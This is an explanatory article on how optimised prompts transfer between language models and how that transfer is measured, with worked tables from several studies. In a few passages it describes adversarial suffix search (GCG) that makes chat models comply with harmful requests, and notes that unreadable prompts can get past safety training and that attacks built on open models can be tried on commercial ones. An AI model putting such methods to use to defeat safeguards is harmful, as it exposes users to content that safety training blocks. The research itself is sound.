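# Transfer of optimised prompts between language models

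## Optimised prompts and how their transfer is measured

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to get a response. People write most prompts by hand, but an optimised prompt comes from a program that tries many candidates on one model, scores the model's responses to each, and keeps the candidate with the best score. The score can be almost anything a computer can count. It is often the share of test questions the model answers correctly, but in security research it may be the share of harmful requests the model answers when it should have refused. The resulting prompt may be a plain English instruction or a string of words with no apparent meaning.

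A prompt found this way transfers when it also works on a model that played no part in the search. It may not, because a search that tests only one model may settle on a peculiarity of that model. When a prompt does transfer, a company can keep using it after switching models. An attacker can also develop an attack on a freely downloadable model and then try it on a commercial one. Transfer might also be evidence about what separately trained models have in common. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interpreted transfer this way in *RLPrompt*, where gibberish prompts from one model kept much of their effect on others. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how one measures transfer.

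### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, usually common words or pieces of rarer ones. A program called the tokeniser splits text into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenisers with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

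The model uses each ID to look up a vector (a list of numbers) in its embedding table. These embedding vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the surrounding text, so the activations at the word "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

After the last layer, the model has to turn a vector into a prediction about what comes next. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the arithmetic. Call the final vector z, and let u_t be an output vector that belongs to token t. The dot product z · u_t is the token's logit, a raw score for how well that token fits. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

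P(t) = exp(z · u_t) / Σ_i exp(z · u_i)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the result is the next-token distribution. To produce a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the distribution of a model's outputs. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested instructions for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on a set of grade-school maths problems. The model solved 34.0% of them with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", but only 58.8% with a longer sentence that also asked for step-by-step work. The gap between the two instructions would be hard to predict from their meaning, which is a large part of the case for searching for prompts automatically.

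### Hard prompts, soft prompts and access to the model

A hard prompt is text that anyone can type into any model, while a soft prompt is a set of vectors fed directly into one model. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to make a soft prompt. Researchers place extra vectors before the input's embedding vectors, then gradually adjust the extra vectors to make the desired output more likely. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The adjusted vectors need not match any token's row in the embedding table. Su and colleagues consider it infeasible to reuse a soft prompt directly on another model because each model has its own embedding space. A later section discusses this problem.

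The search methods available depend on access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, read its activations and compute how its output would respond to a small change in the input. With a closed model, outsiders can only send queries and read the responses. The hosted models that Chlenski and colleagues studied also returned probabilities for the 19 most likely first tokens, but the study had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because they returned none.

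### Searching with gradients

Finding the best hard prompt by trying every combination is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and five places to fill give about 3 × 10²³ combinations. One family of methods narrows the search using the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to an embedding vector would raise the score fastest. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, only swapped for other tokens, but the gradient can still help identify which swaps are worth trying.

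Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this idea to find short strings that cause errors on almost any input. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, turned it to useful work, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Their prompt puts the review first, then a few "trigger" tokens, then a blank for the model to fill. The search runs as follows:

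1. Fill the trigger positions with placeholders and run the model on a batch of labelled reviews, recording the probability it gives to words that stand for the right label.
2. Compute the gradient of the log of that probability with respect to the embedding of one trigger token.
3. Take the dot product of this gradient with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This estimates how much each swap would help, at little cost.
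4. Shortlist the most promising tokens. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship that holds only roughly, so run the model with each shortlisted token on a fresh batch and keep whichever does best.
5. Repeat many times, and return the prompt that scored highest on separate development data.

On a standard set of film reviews, this raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4%. It raised the accuracy of the older BERT from 63.2% to 82.3%. The best trigger tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Such ungrammatical text is typical of the method, because it selects tokens only by their score.

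Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, applies the same cycle of shortlisting and testing to chat models. It searches for an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request, and scores each candidate by how much more likely it makes the model to comply. All of these methods need gradients from the source model, so in practice that model must have open weights.

### Searching with a language model

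A second approach has a language model write the candidate prompts. In Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), Yang and colleagues' method, the model receives a description of the task, a few example problems and a list of earlier instructions with their scores, arranged from worst to best. It then writes several new instructions. A second model, the scorer, attempts a set of training problems with each new instruction. The instructions and their scores are added to the list, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the steps run out. The best instruction for PaLM 2-L on the maths problems was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%.

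This loop has two models, and the scorer is the one that matters for questions of transfer. Yang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 write instructions for PaLM 2-L. Those instructions count as optimised for PaLM 2-L because its scores determined which ones were kept.

In OPRO, the model that writes new prompts receives only a score for each attempt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the full trace, including the model's reasoning, any tool use, and written feedback such as a compiler error. A language model reads the trace, identifies which part of the prompt led to the failures, and rewrites it. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates and is tested on a larger validation set. The next round starts from a prompt that is among the best on at least some individual tasks, even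 if its average is unremarkable, because always building on the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck.

Neither OPRO nor GEPA needs gradients, so both work on closed models. Optimised prompts can be long. In one case, the starting prompt was a one-line instruction to GPT-4.1 Mini to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The final version fills most of a page with advice, including that the first search often covers only one of the topics in the question and that the new query should target whatever is missing. Much of this advice concerns the task rather than GPT-4.1 Mini, which is one reason to expect such prompts to help other models, though this has to be tested.

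### Source, target and the tokeniser in between

The source model is the one on which a prompt was optimised, and the target model is the one that then receives the prompt unchanged. Researchers with several models can test every prompt on every model and record the scores in a transfer matrix. The diagonal holds each model's score with its own prompt, and the other cells hold its scores with the other models' prompts. Papers lay out the matrix differently. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a study of automatically shortened prompts, puts sources in the columns, while *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) puts them in the rows. Misreading the layout reverses the direction of transfer, and the two directions between a pair of models can give different results, as they did in the eleven-model matrix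 of Chlenski and colleagues.

A target model that receives a prompt unchanged gets the same string of characters, but it may not get the same tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism". GPT-4's tokeniser splits the middle of the word into "establish" and "ment", GPT-4o's splits it into "est" and "ablishment", and an older one from GPT-3 keeps "establishment" whole. All three start the word with the token "ant", but its ID is 519 for GPT-4, 493 for GPT-4o and 415 for GPT-3. The number of tokens can also differ. "2 + 2 = 4" is five tokens under the GPT-3 tokeniser and seven under the other two. Tokenisers can also change between less distant generations of models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokeniser, under which the same input can take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens.

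Tokeniser differences matter most for prompts from gradient-guided search. The search chooses individual token IDs, which don't refer to the same tokens in a model with a different vocabulary. Researchers therefore have to convert the IDs back into text and retokenise it with the target's tokeniser. The text can then split at different points, giving the target tokens that the search never considered. Retokenising can change the prompt even on the source model. For example, a search may pick "dog" followed by "s", but the tokeniser may encode the joined text as the single token "dogs". Readable instructions should be less affected, since most tokenisers keep common words whole.

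The effect of a tokeniser on a model's behaviour is hard to isolate because models usually differ in many other ways. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, varying only the tokeniser, and found notable differences in performance on standard benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because each model trained on the same number of tokens, which meant about 100 gigabytes of text for one tokeniser and 471 for another. As a check, the researchers retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text. They did not test optimised prompts, so the share of failed transfers caused by tokenisers is still unknown.

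### Retained gain

Suppose a transferred prompt gives the target a score of 78%. That number alone does not reveal whether the prompt helped. One also needs the target's baseline, meaning its score with some ordinary starting prompt, and its score with a prompt optimised for it directly. *ConceptMix++* (2025), a study of image-generating models, compares transferred prompts with both. The three scores combine into a single figure, the retained gain:

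retained gain = (score with transferred prompt − baseline) / (score with own optimised prompt − baseline)

The bottom half of the fraction is the target's native gain, the improvement that a prompt brings on the model it was optimised for. A retained gain of 100% means that the borrowed prompt did as well as the target's own, and 0% means that it did nothing. Here is an invented example with three models, each with its own optimised prompt:

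| Target model | Baseline | A's prompt | B's prompt | C's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| B | 40% | 46% | 50% | 38% |
| C | 80% | 78% | 80% | 82% |

A's prompt raises model B's score from 40% to 46%, while B's own prompt raises it to 50%, so the retained gain is 6/10, or 60%. For C's prompt on model A, the retained gain is 12/10, or 120%. Values above 100% are possible because no search is certain to find the best prompt. For C's prompt on model B, it is −2/10, or −20%, which means that B would have done better with the baseline prompt. A's prompt scores 78% on model C, its highest score on any model, but its retained gain there is −100%. This is a drop of only two points from the baseline, but C's own prompt gains only two points.

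Subtracting the baseline makes a large difference. Su and colleagues report transfer between tasks as a plain ratio, the transferred prompt's score divided by the score of a prompt trained for the purpose. On one set of film reviews, a trained soft prompt took the model T5 to 96.5%, while a random prompt that had learned nothing scored 49.7%, about what coin-flipping would give. The plain ratio credits the random prompt with 51.5% of full performance. Its retained gain, with coin-flipping as the baseline, is roughly zero. (Su and colleagues do print the random prompt's results next to the others, so readers can make the correction themselves.)

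The retained gain is undefined when the native gain is zero, because the formula divides by the native gain. This happened in Lesort and colleagues' chess-puzzle benchmark, where none of six search methods raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna above its baseline of 31.72%.

A negative native gain is more misleading, because the formula still gives a number. *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a fact-recall task. GPT2-XL scored 16.98% with handwritten prompts, 15.42% with prompts that AutoPrompt had optimised for it, and 18.34% with prompts optimised for BERT. The BERT prompts worked best, yet the formula gives 1.36/−1.56, or −87%. For such models, the only sensible course is to report the gain over baseline in percentage points and omit the ratio.

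The three ways of reporting one result can leave very different impressions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model in the chess benchmark, solved 14.49% of the puzzles with a one-sentence instruction, 16.28% with its own prompts from the best method, and 17.59% with a prompt from a different model. The last score is poor, with more than four in five puzzles still unsolved. It is a modest gain of 3.10 points over the one-sentence instruction, but a retained gain of 173%. The retained gain is the least reliable of the three measures here because it is calculated from a native gain of just 1.79 points. The score with DeepSeek's own prompts had a standard deviation of 0.31 points across runs, and a shift of that size could move the retained gain to 148% or 209%.

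The retained gain also depends on the baseline. OPRO's best instruction improved on an empty prompt by 46.2 points and on "Let's think step by step" by 8.4. A borrowed prompt that scored 75% on the same problems would retain 89% of the gain over the empty prompt, but 38% of the gain over "Let's think step by step". This problem mostly doesn't affect attack studies, which measure the attack success rate. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request in its plain form, the baseline is close to zero, so the raw rate and the gain are almost the same.

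All of these scores should come from test items that the search never used. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 searches that ended in a changed prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used in the search and 5.2 points on new ones. Of the 12 prompts that improved accuracy on the search items, three lowered it on the new items. A native gain measured on the search items is therefore likely to be too large, which makes transfer look worse than it is. If the source's search used those same items, the borrowed prompt's score may also be inflated, and transfer could then look either better or worse than it is.

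## Fact-retrieval prompts tried on fifteen models

The fact-recall study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, cited above for its example of a negative native gain, is one of the earliest systematic tests of transfer. They ran AutoPrompt on 15 models and tried the prompts from each model on all the others. The models date from around 2019, have between 60 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and have since been superseded. None had been trained to follow instructions as chat models are, so a prompt had to make the right answer a likely way to fill a gap in the text.

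Six of the 15 models were masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill a gap using the words on both sides. Four were versions of GPT-2, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. The other five were versions of BART and T5, which read the whole input with one part of the network and write the output with another.

Each fact in the test links a subject to an object through a relation, as "place of birth" links Dante to Florence. There are 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. For every relation, AutoPrompt searched for five tokens to place between the subject and a blank, and the model scored a point if its most likely word for the blank was the right object. The five tokens must convey which relation is meant. The baseline was a set of handwritten prompts such as "Dante was born in", followed by the blank.

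Models with different vocabularies would normally choose from different lists of answers. To make the scores comparable, the researchers used only the 11,511 items that appear in every model's vocabulary and dropped any fact whose answer was not among them. This left 25,358 test facts.

### How much of the gain carried over

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, scored highest with its own optimised prompts, answering 50.09% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.82% with handwritten prompts. The table below shows how the other 14 models did with BERT-base's optimised prompts. The accuracies come from Rakotonirina and colleagues, and the retained gains are calculated from them using the handwritten prompts as the baseline.

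| Target model | Handwritten prompts | Own optimised prompts | BERT-base's prompts | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.81% | 49.52% | 47.01% | 82% |
| DistilBERT | 6.75% | 29.79% | 15.75% | 39% |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.36% | 39.63% | 32.31% | 45% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.63% | 44.12% | 37.79% | 49% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 23.80% | 41.17% | 31.71% | 46% |
| GPT-2 | 7.23% | 11.36% | 4.70% | −61% |
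| GPT-2 medium | 13.74% | 18.59% | 14.38% | 13% |
| GPT-2 large | 15.50% | 12.91% | 17.95% | no native gain |
| GPT-2 XL | 16.98% | 15.42% | 18.34% | no native gain |
| BART-base | 22.95% | 39.63% | 28.98% | 36% |
| BART-large | 27.07% | 26.56% | 26.73% | no native gain |
| T5-small | 14.94% | 31.44% | 15.78% | 5% |
| T5-base | 24.35% | 39.59% | 29.26% | 32% |
| T5-large | 28.21% | 42.00% | 32.32% | 30% |

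(RoBERTa-base and BART-base have identical native scores in the paper. One of them may be a misprint, since the printed average for that column is slightly lower than its entries imply.)

Transfer worked best on BERT-large, which was trained on the same text as BERT-base and is about three times the size. Its retained gain is (47.01 − 35.81) / (49.52 − 35.81), or 82%. The RoBERTa models retained a little under half of the gain and T5-large retained 30%, while the smallest GPT-2 did worse with BERT-base's prompts than with the handwritten ones. The median retained gain for the 11 models with a meaningful ratio is 36%.

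BERT-base's prompts beat the handwritten ones on 12 of the 14 targets, but the handwritten prompts were not hard to beat. The study also tested a method from *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). This method collects candidate wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object, adds paraphrases by translating prompts into German and back, and keeps the candidate that scores best on the target model. The readable prompts it chose beat BERT-base's on every target except BERT-large and DistilBERT. Testing a few dozen readable wordings on the target would therefore usually have worked better than borrowing BERT-base's unreadable prompts.

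BERT-base was also an unusually good source. Prompts from T5-large did worse than handwritten prompts on 13 of the other 14 models. The exception was T5-base, where they retained only 15% of the native gain. On BERT-base they scored 20.83%, compared with 34.82% for handwritten prompts, although BERT-base's prompts had helped T5-large. Prompts from GPT-2 medium did worse than handwritten ones on nine of 14 models.

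Larger source models tended to produce prompts that transferred worse. For each source, Rakotonirina and colleagues calculated how far its prompts fell short, on average, of the targets' own prompts. This shortfall had a correlation of 0.6 with the source's size. They had no clear explanation. The correlation may have more to do with GPT-2 than with size. On the two largest models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 large, AutoPrompt had failed to beat handwritten prompts even without transfer, and prompts that don't help their own source are unlikely to help another model.

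### Guessing the most common answer

A model can do fairly well on this test without recalling any facts, because some relations have one very common answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that more than half of the answers for "native language" are French. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' version of the test, always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 26.91%. BERT-base's prompts averaged 26.87% over all 15 models, including BERT-base itself. The comparison slightly favours guessing, because it requires knowing which answers are most common in the test set.

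AutoPrompt can learn to exploit answers that are common among the facts it uses in its search. Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and known answers from the prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that the ban was not enough. For the relation "position held", AutoPrompt had found the prompt "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which made BERT-base answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

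Zhong and colleagues then divided the test facts by whether one could predict them from the training facts alone. They counted a fact as easy if a simple word-counting classifier got it right, or if a BERT model did after they randomised some or all of its parameters and retrained it on the training facts. Compared with handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt's prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 41.5% to 68.2% on easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on hard facts.

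Most of BERT-base's native gain therefore seems to come from better guessing. The same may be true of the part that transfers, since a word like "consecrated" would probably push other models towards "bishop" too. Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on a harder set of facts, with similar results. But that set leaves out only facts that can be guessed from names, such as the nationality of someone with an Italian-sounding name. It still has plenty of common answers, and in Zhong and colleagues' tests, always guessing the most common answer scored 23.8% on the harder set and 22.0% on the full one.

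### Searching with two models at once

AutoPrompt normally uses the source model both to shortlist tokens and to choose among them. Rakotonirina and colleagues split these steps between two models, a generator that makes the shortlist and an evaluator that chooses from it. A token must then score well with both models to enter the prompt, which should make the prompt less dependent on the peculiarities of either one.

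With BERT-base as the generator and T5-large as the evaluator, average accuracy over the 15 models rose from 26.87% to 29.48%. This average includes both models used in the search, so it doesn't measure transfer alone. But the improvement was about the same on the other 13 models, where the average rose from 24.67% with BERT-base's prompts to 27.43% with the pair's. On those 13 models, handwritten prompts averaged 20.55% and native prompts about 31%. BERT-base's prompts therefore retained about 40% of the native prompts' gain over handwritten ones, and the pair's prompts retained about two-thirds. On BERT-base itself, however, accuracy fell from 50.09% to 41.13%.

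Other pairs did worse. BERT-base with GPT-2 medium as evaluator averaged 26.99%, hardly better than BERT-base alone. T5-large with GPT-2 medium averaged 15.98%, below both the 18.88% for T5-large alone and the 22.00% for handwritten prompts.

The researchers had picked these models for their native scores because someone preparing prompts for a future model can't know in advance which will transfer to it. In a further test with BERT-base as the generator and each of the 15 models in turn as the evaluator, the evaluator's native score correlated only weakly (0.22) with the pair's average. Even so, most of the other evaluators gave better transfer than BERT-base did in both roles.

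The paired searches also show that prompts optimised on a target model can be far from the best available for it. GPT-2 XL scored 23.19% with prompts from the search that paired BERT-base with GPT-2 medium, compared with 15.42% with those AutoPrompt had found using GPT-2 XL itself. GPT-2 XL's own prompts therefore brought no gain at least partly because the search missed better ones.

### What the better prompts had in common

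The prompts from the pair of BERT-base and T5-large look much like those from BERT-base alone. For the relation "location", BERT-base alone produced "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in" and the pair produced "specialisedingly based headquarters in". Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for subtler differences that might explain why the pair's prompts transferred better.

They expected these prompts to be closer in meaning to the handwritten ones, but found the reverse. The prompts did contain a higher share of real English words (86.0%) than BERT-base's (81.7%), though a lower share than the handwritten ones (99.4%). This would be expected if differences between tokenisers hinder transfer. But real words were clearly not enough, since the prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 medium had the highest share of any optimised set (88.6%) and transferred barely better than BERT-base's.

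*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) tests readable wording more directly by comparing searches with and without a small reward for fluent text. The searches ran on GPT-2 large with a film-review task, and the prompts were then tested on four larger models. Prompts found with the fluency reward scored higher on all four, but by at most 2.2 points, and each difference was smaller than the standard errors of the scores. The experiment is too noisy to show whether the effect is real.

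The prompts also differed in how they spread information over their five tokens. Both sets relied most on the last token, but BERT-base's prompts relied on it more heavily, and deleting it caused a huge drop in their accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the pair's prompts kept 27.9% of their accuracy, compared with 23.0% for BERT-base's, but that gap is smaller than the variation between shuffles.

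A prompt that doesn't depend on one position might well suit a wider range of models. But T5-large's own prompts transferred badly, even though they also coped well with deletion and kept 36.0% of their accuracy after shuffling. The pair's prompts may simply have inherited these traits from T5-large. Rakotonirina and colleagues caution that they have not shown that any of the differences cause better transfer. Testing this would require searching for prompts with a given trait and checking whether they transfer better.

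### Nonsense prompts from small models on larger ones

Deng and colleagues got more encouraging results from RLPrompt, on an easier task. RLPrompt trains a small network to write a prompt one token at a time. The source model tries each prompt on a set of labelled examples, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that it writes high-scoring prompts more often. In the main transfer test, models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative by comparing how well "great" and "terrible" fitted a blank. A model only has to choose between two words, and random guessing scores about 50%.

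The researchers optimised two-token prompts for three sizes of RoBERTa and four sizes of GPT-2, then tried them on all seven models. Prompts optimised for RoBERTa-base scored 89.9% on RoBERTa-large, almost as much as the 90.7% that RoBERTa-large reached with its own. (The caption of the published matrix puts the source models in the columns, but the axis labels put them in the rows, and only the labels match the paper's description of the results.)

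The matrix has no baselines, but the paper separately gives 82.8% for RoBERTa-large with the handwritten prompt "It was". That is enough to calculate retained gains for one target:

| Source of the prompts | Score on RoBERTa-large | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 77.2% | −71% |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.9% | 90% |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82.5% | −4% |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7% | 49% |
| GPT-2 medium | 90.5% | 97% |
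| GPT-2 large | 87.8% | 63% |

These results are better than most of those for fact retrieval, and the success of GPT-2 medium shows that prompts can transfer well between different types of model. But prompts from the two smallest source models, DistilRoBERTa and DistilGPT-2, did worse than the prompt "It was". DistilRoBERTa's prompts scored only 59.8% on GPT-2 large.

Deng and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer more easily from smaller models to larger ones than the other way round. Some GPT-2 results fit this pattern. For example, GPT-2 small scored 69.6% with GPT-2 large's prompts and 80.5% with its own. But RoBERTa-large's prompts lost less than two points on DistilRoBERTa, so results from seven models in two families don't establish a general rule.

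*Hard Prompts Made Easy* reports bigger losses across a larger jump in size. AutoPrompt's prompts for GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters, scored 87.56% on that model and 65.28% on OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion. They still improved on the 58.72% that OPT-6.7B scored without them. The paper has no prompts optimised for OPT-6.7B itself, so one cannot calculate how much of the possible gain this was.

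Deng and colleagues' own analysis suggests a more ordinary explanation for some of the gibberish transfer that they take as a sign of shared structure. The sentiment prompts often contained words such as "Absolutely", "Totally" and "downright", which could easily come before "great" or "terrible" in normal English. "Absolutely" alone scored 91.7% on RoBERTa-large and 87.8% on GPT-2 large, about as well as the optimised prompts. A prompt like that could transfer between two models simply because both had learned how people use the word.

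Similar answers also don't imply similar processing. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) ran AutoPrompt on two models from the OPT family, using the same source of facts as Rakotonirina and colleagues. On the larger model, AutoPrompt's prompts scored 46.1%, against 28.8% for human-written ones. The researchers then measured how far different prompts activated the same internal units, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33 to 66, but prompts of different kinds, such as human-written and machine-made ones, overlapped by only 13 to 26. If one model can do the same task in such different ways, a prompt that works on two models may work differently on each.

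RLPrompt's other transfer test used longer prompts to make GPT-2 models rewrite negative reviews as positive ones, and vice versa. Transferred prompts always beat random tokens. On the smallest models they also beat handwritten instructions, but on GPT-2 large and XL the handwritten instructions generally did better. Later models became much better at following plain requests, and in *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) described the original aim of replacing handwritten prompts with gibberish as "somewhat obsolete". They still studied unreadable prompts, partly because such prompts can also get past a model's safety training.

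## Unreadable prompts that stand in for ordinary instructions

AutoPrompt and RLPrompt search for any prompt that raises accuracy on a task. A search can also try to reproduce the effect of one particular instruction, as Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) did in *Prompts have evil twins* for 100 everyday requests to a chat model. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had much the same effect on the model. The researchers call such a string an evil twin of the original prompt. Twins are a harder test of transfer than the film-review prompts, because the model has to answer a specific request rather than choose between two words.

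### What makes a prompt a twin

After any prompt, a model gives each possible response some probability. Two prompts are twins to the extent that these probabilities match. Melamed and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(d | p) be the probability that the model responds to prompt p with text d. For an original prompt p* and a candidate p, the divergence is

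KL = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)], over responses d to p*

It is zero only when the two prompts give every response the same probability. Nobody can average over every possible response, so the researchers sampled 100 responses to each original prompt and averaged over those.

The search tries to make this average as small as possible. The first term depends only on the original prompt, so no choice of p can change it. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising what is left:

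log P(d₁ | p) + log P(d₂ | p) + … + log P(d₁₀₀ | p)

This is maximum-likelihood estimation, the statistical method of choosing the explanation that makes the data most probable. Here the data are the sampled responses and the explanation is a prompt. The search therefore needs only the responses, not the original prompt.

Melamed and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient method described earlier, on Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. They started the search either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from a prompt suggested by GPT-4 (a warm start). To get the suggestions, they showed GPT-4 the sampled responses and asked it for prompts that could have produced them. The final prompts had a lower divergence than GPT-4's suggestions in 92% of comparisons after a warm start and 54% after a cold start.

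For the soil request, GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4, compared with 3.7 for the twin. With natural logarithms, 3.7 means that a typical response is about 40 times less likely after the twin than after the original. Over a response of 100 tokens, that is a difference of about 4% per token.

As with AutoPrompt, the gibberish arises because the search selects tokens only by their score. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that this score omits how likely the prompt is as a piece of text. The probability of a prompt p given a response d is proportional to P(d | p) × P(p), and maximum likelihood drops P(p). The researchers restored it and used a sampling method that starts from a fluent question. On a set of factual questions, this gave readable prompts that made the right answer only slightly less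 likely than the original questions did. But GCG with the same extra factor and a random start still produced unreadable text. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), which covers prompts that change a model's persona, also found that searches starting from readable text gave more readable results. The strange look of a twin is therefore partly a product of how the search ran, and doesn't show that models respond best to gibberish.

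### Vicuna's twins on other models

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-start twins to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 then rated how well each response answered the original request, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully). The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
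| Mistral Small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

The 13 target models had a median of 63 top ratings, not far below the 71 for Vicuna-7B, the source model. Gemini Pro did better than the source. These results are much better than those of AutoPrompt's fact-retrieval prompts.

However, all of these twins began as readable prompts from GPT-4, and many still contain large pieces of them. The twin for a request to compare active and regular listening is "priewererve difference between active and regular listeningUP", which most people could answer. For a request to explain the phrase "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the search left GPT-4's suggestion unchanged, so this "evil twin" is an ordinary English question. The researchers did not report how the untouched suggestions would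 have scored on the 14 models. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the search added anything that transferred or the other models just responded to the English that remained.

The rating is also a much looser measure than the divergence. A response can answer the original request faithfully even if the target model would rarely have given it after the original prompt. A low rating may not mean that the twin had no effect. The GPT and Claude models got mostly 1s and 3s, with few ratings in between, and some of the 1s could have gone to replies that sensibly asked what the user meant by a garbled message.

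### Larger and smaller models

In a second experiment, Melamed and colleagues made twins of 100 ordinary sentences from a cold start, without a readable starting point. They did this on each of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured every twin's divergence on all seven. Pythia models are open-weight and differ in size, but were trained on the same data in the same order.

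They compared each twin's divergence on the target model with its divergence on the source. Moving twins from the smallest model to the largest roughly doubled their average divergence, from 13.29 to 28.45. Moving them from the largest to the smallest reduced it slightly, from 19.72 to 17.96. They concluded that twins transfer very well from larger models to smaller ones but less well the other way.

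That comparison favours small targets, because every set of twins, including those made on the largest model, had a lower average divergence on the 70-million-parameter model than on the largest one. Comparing a borrowed twin with the target's own twins, as the retained gain does, is fairer. The smallest model's twins had a divergence 44% higher on the largest model than that model's own twins did. In the other direction, the excess was 35%. Averaged over all 21 pairs of sizes, the excess was 25% when twins moved to a larger model and 24% when they moved to a smaller one, so most of the asymmetry disappears. These results support a rule about size no better than RLPrompt's results do, from which Deng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion.

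The Pythia results show that twins lose some of their effect even when transferred between closely related models. The results are not enough to determine how much of the effect remains, because that would require the divergence of an unrelated prompt as a baseline.

### Garbled passages with the original words left in

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) garbled short passages instead of instructions, then asked ordinary questions about them. They included a baseline for words left over from the original passages. Their search started with a passage's words shuffled and exclamation marks scattered among them. It used gradients from Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to propose token swaps, and kept the version from which the two models together were most likely to reconstruct the original. One original passage was "Carly collected 7 starfish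 with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version is full of code fragments and stray words such as "algebra dinner!", but it still contains "seastar collected the", "starfish with", "arms" and all three numbers.

The researchers tested five other models: two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One test used 100 invented facts about fictional companies and people, so no model could answer from memory. The other used 100 fairly easy maths problems. The table gives average accuracy, with the shuffled starting text as the baseline. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the accuracy gap between the shuffled and original text that the search closed.

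| Test | Shuffled words with noise | Garbled by search | Original text | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 59% |
| Maths problems | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 44% |

For the invented facts, the share is (0.80 − 0.54) / (0.98 − 0.54), or 59%. Duan and colleagues instead report that the models recovered 82.0% and 61.6% of their original accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy from shuffled words. By that measure, the shuffled words alone would recover 55% and 31%.

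These shares are rough. When the researchers put the passage and the question in separate messages, the search closed 68% of the gap on invented facts and 31% on maths. Results for individual models changed more, with Llama-3-8B's share on the maths problems falling from 80% to 20%.

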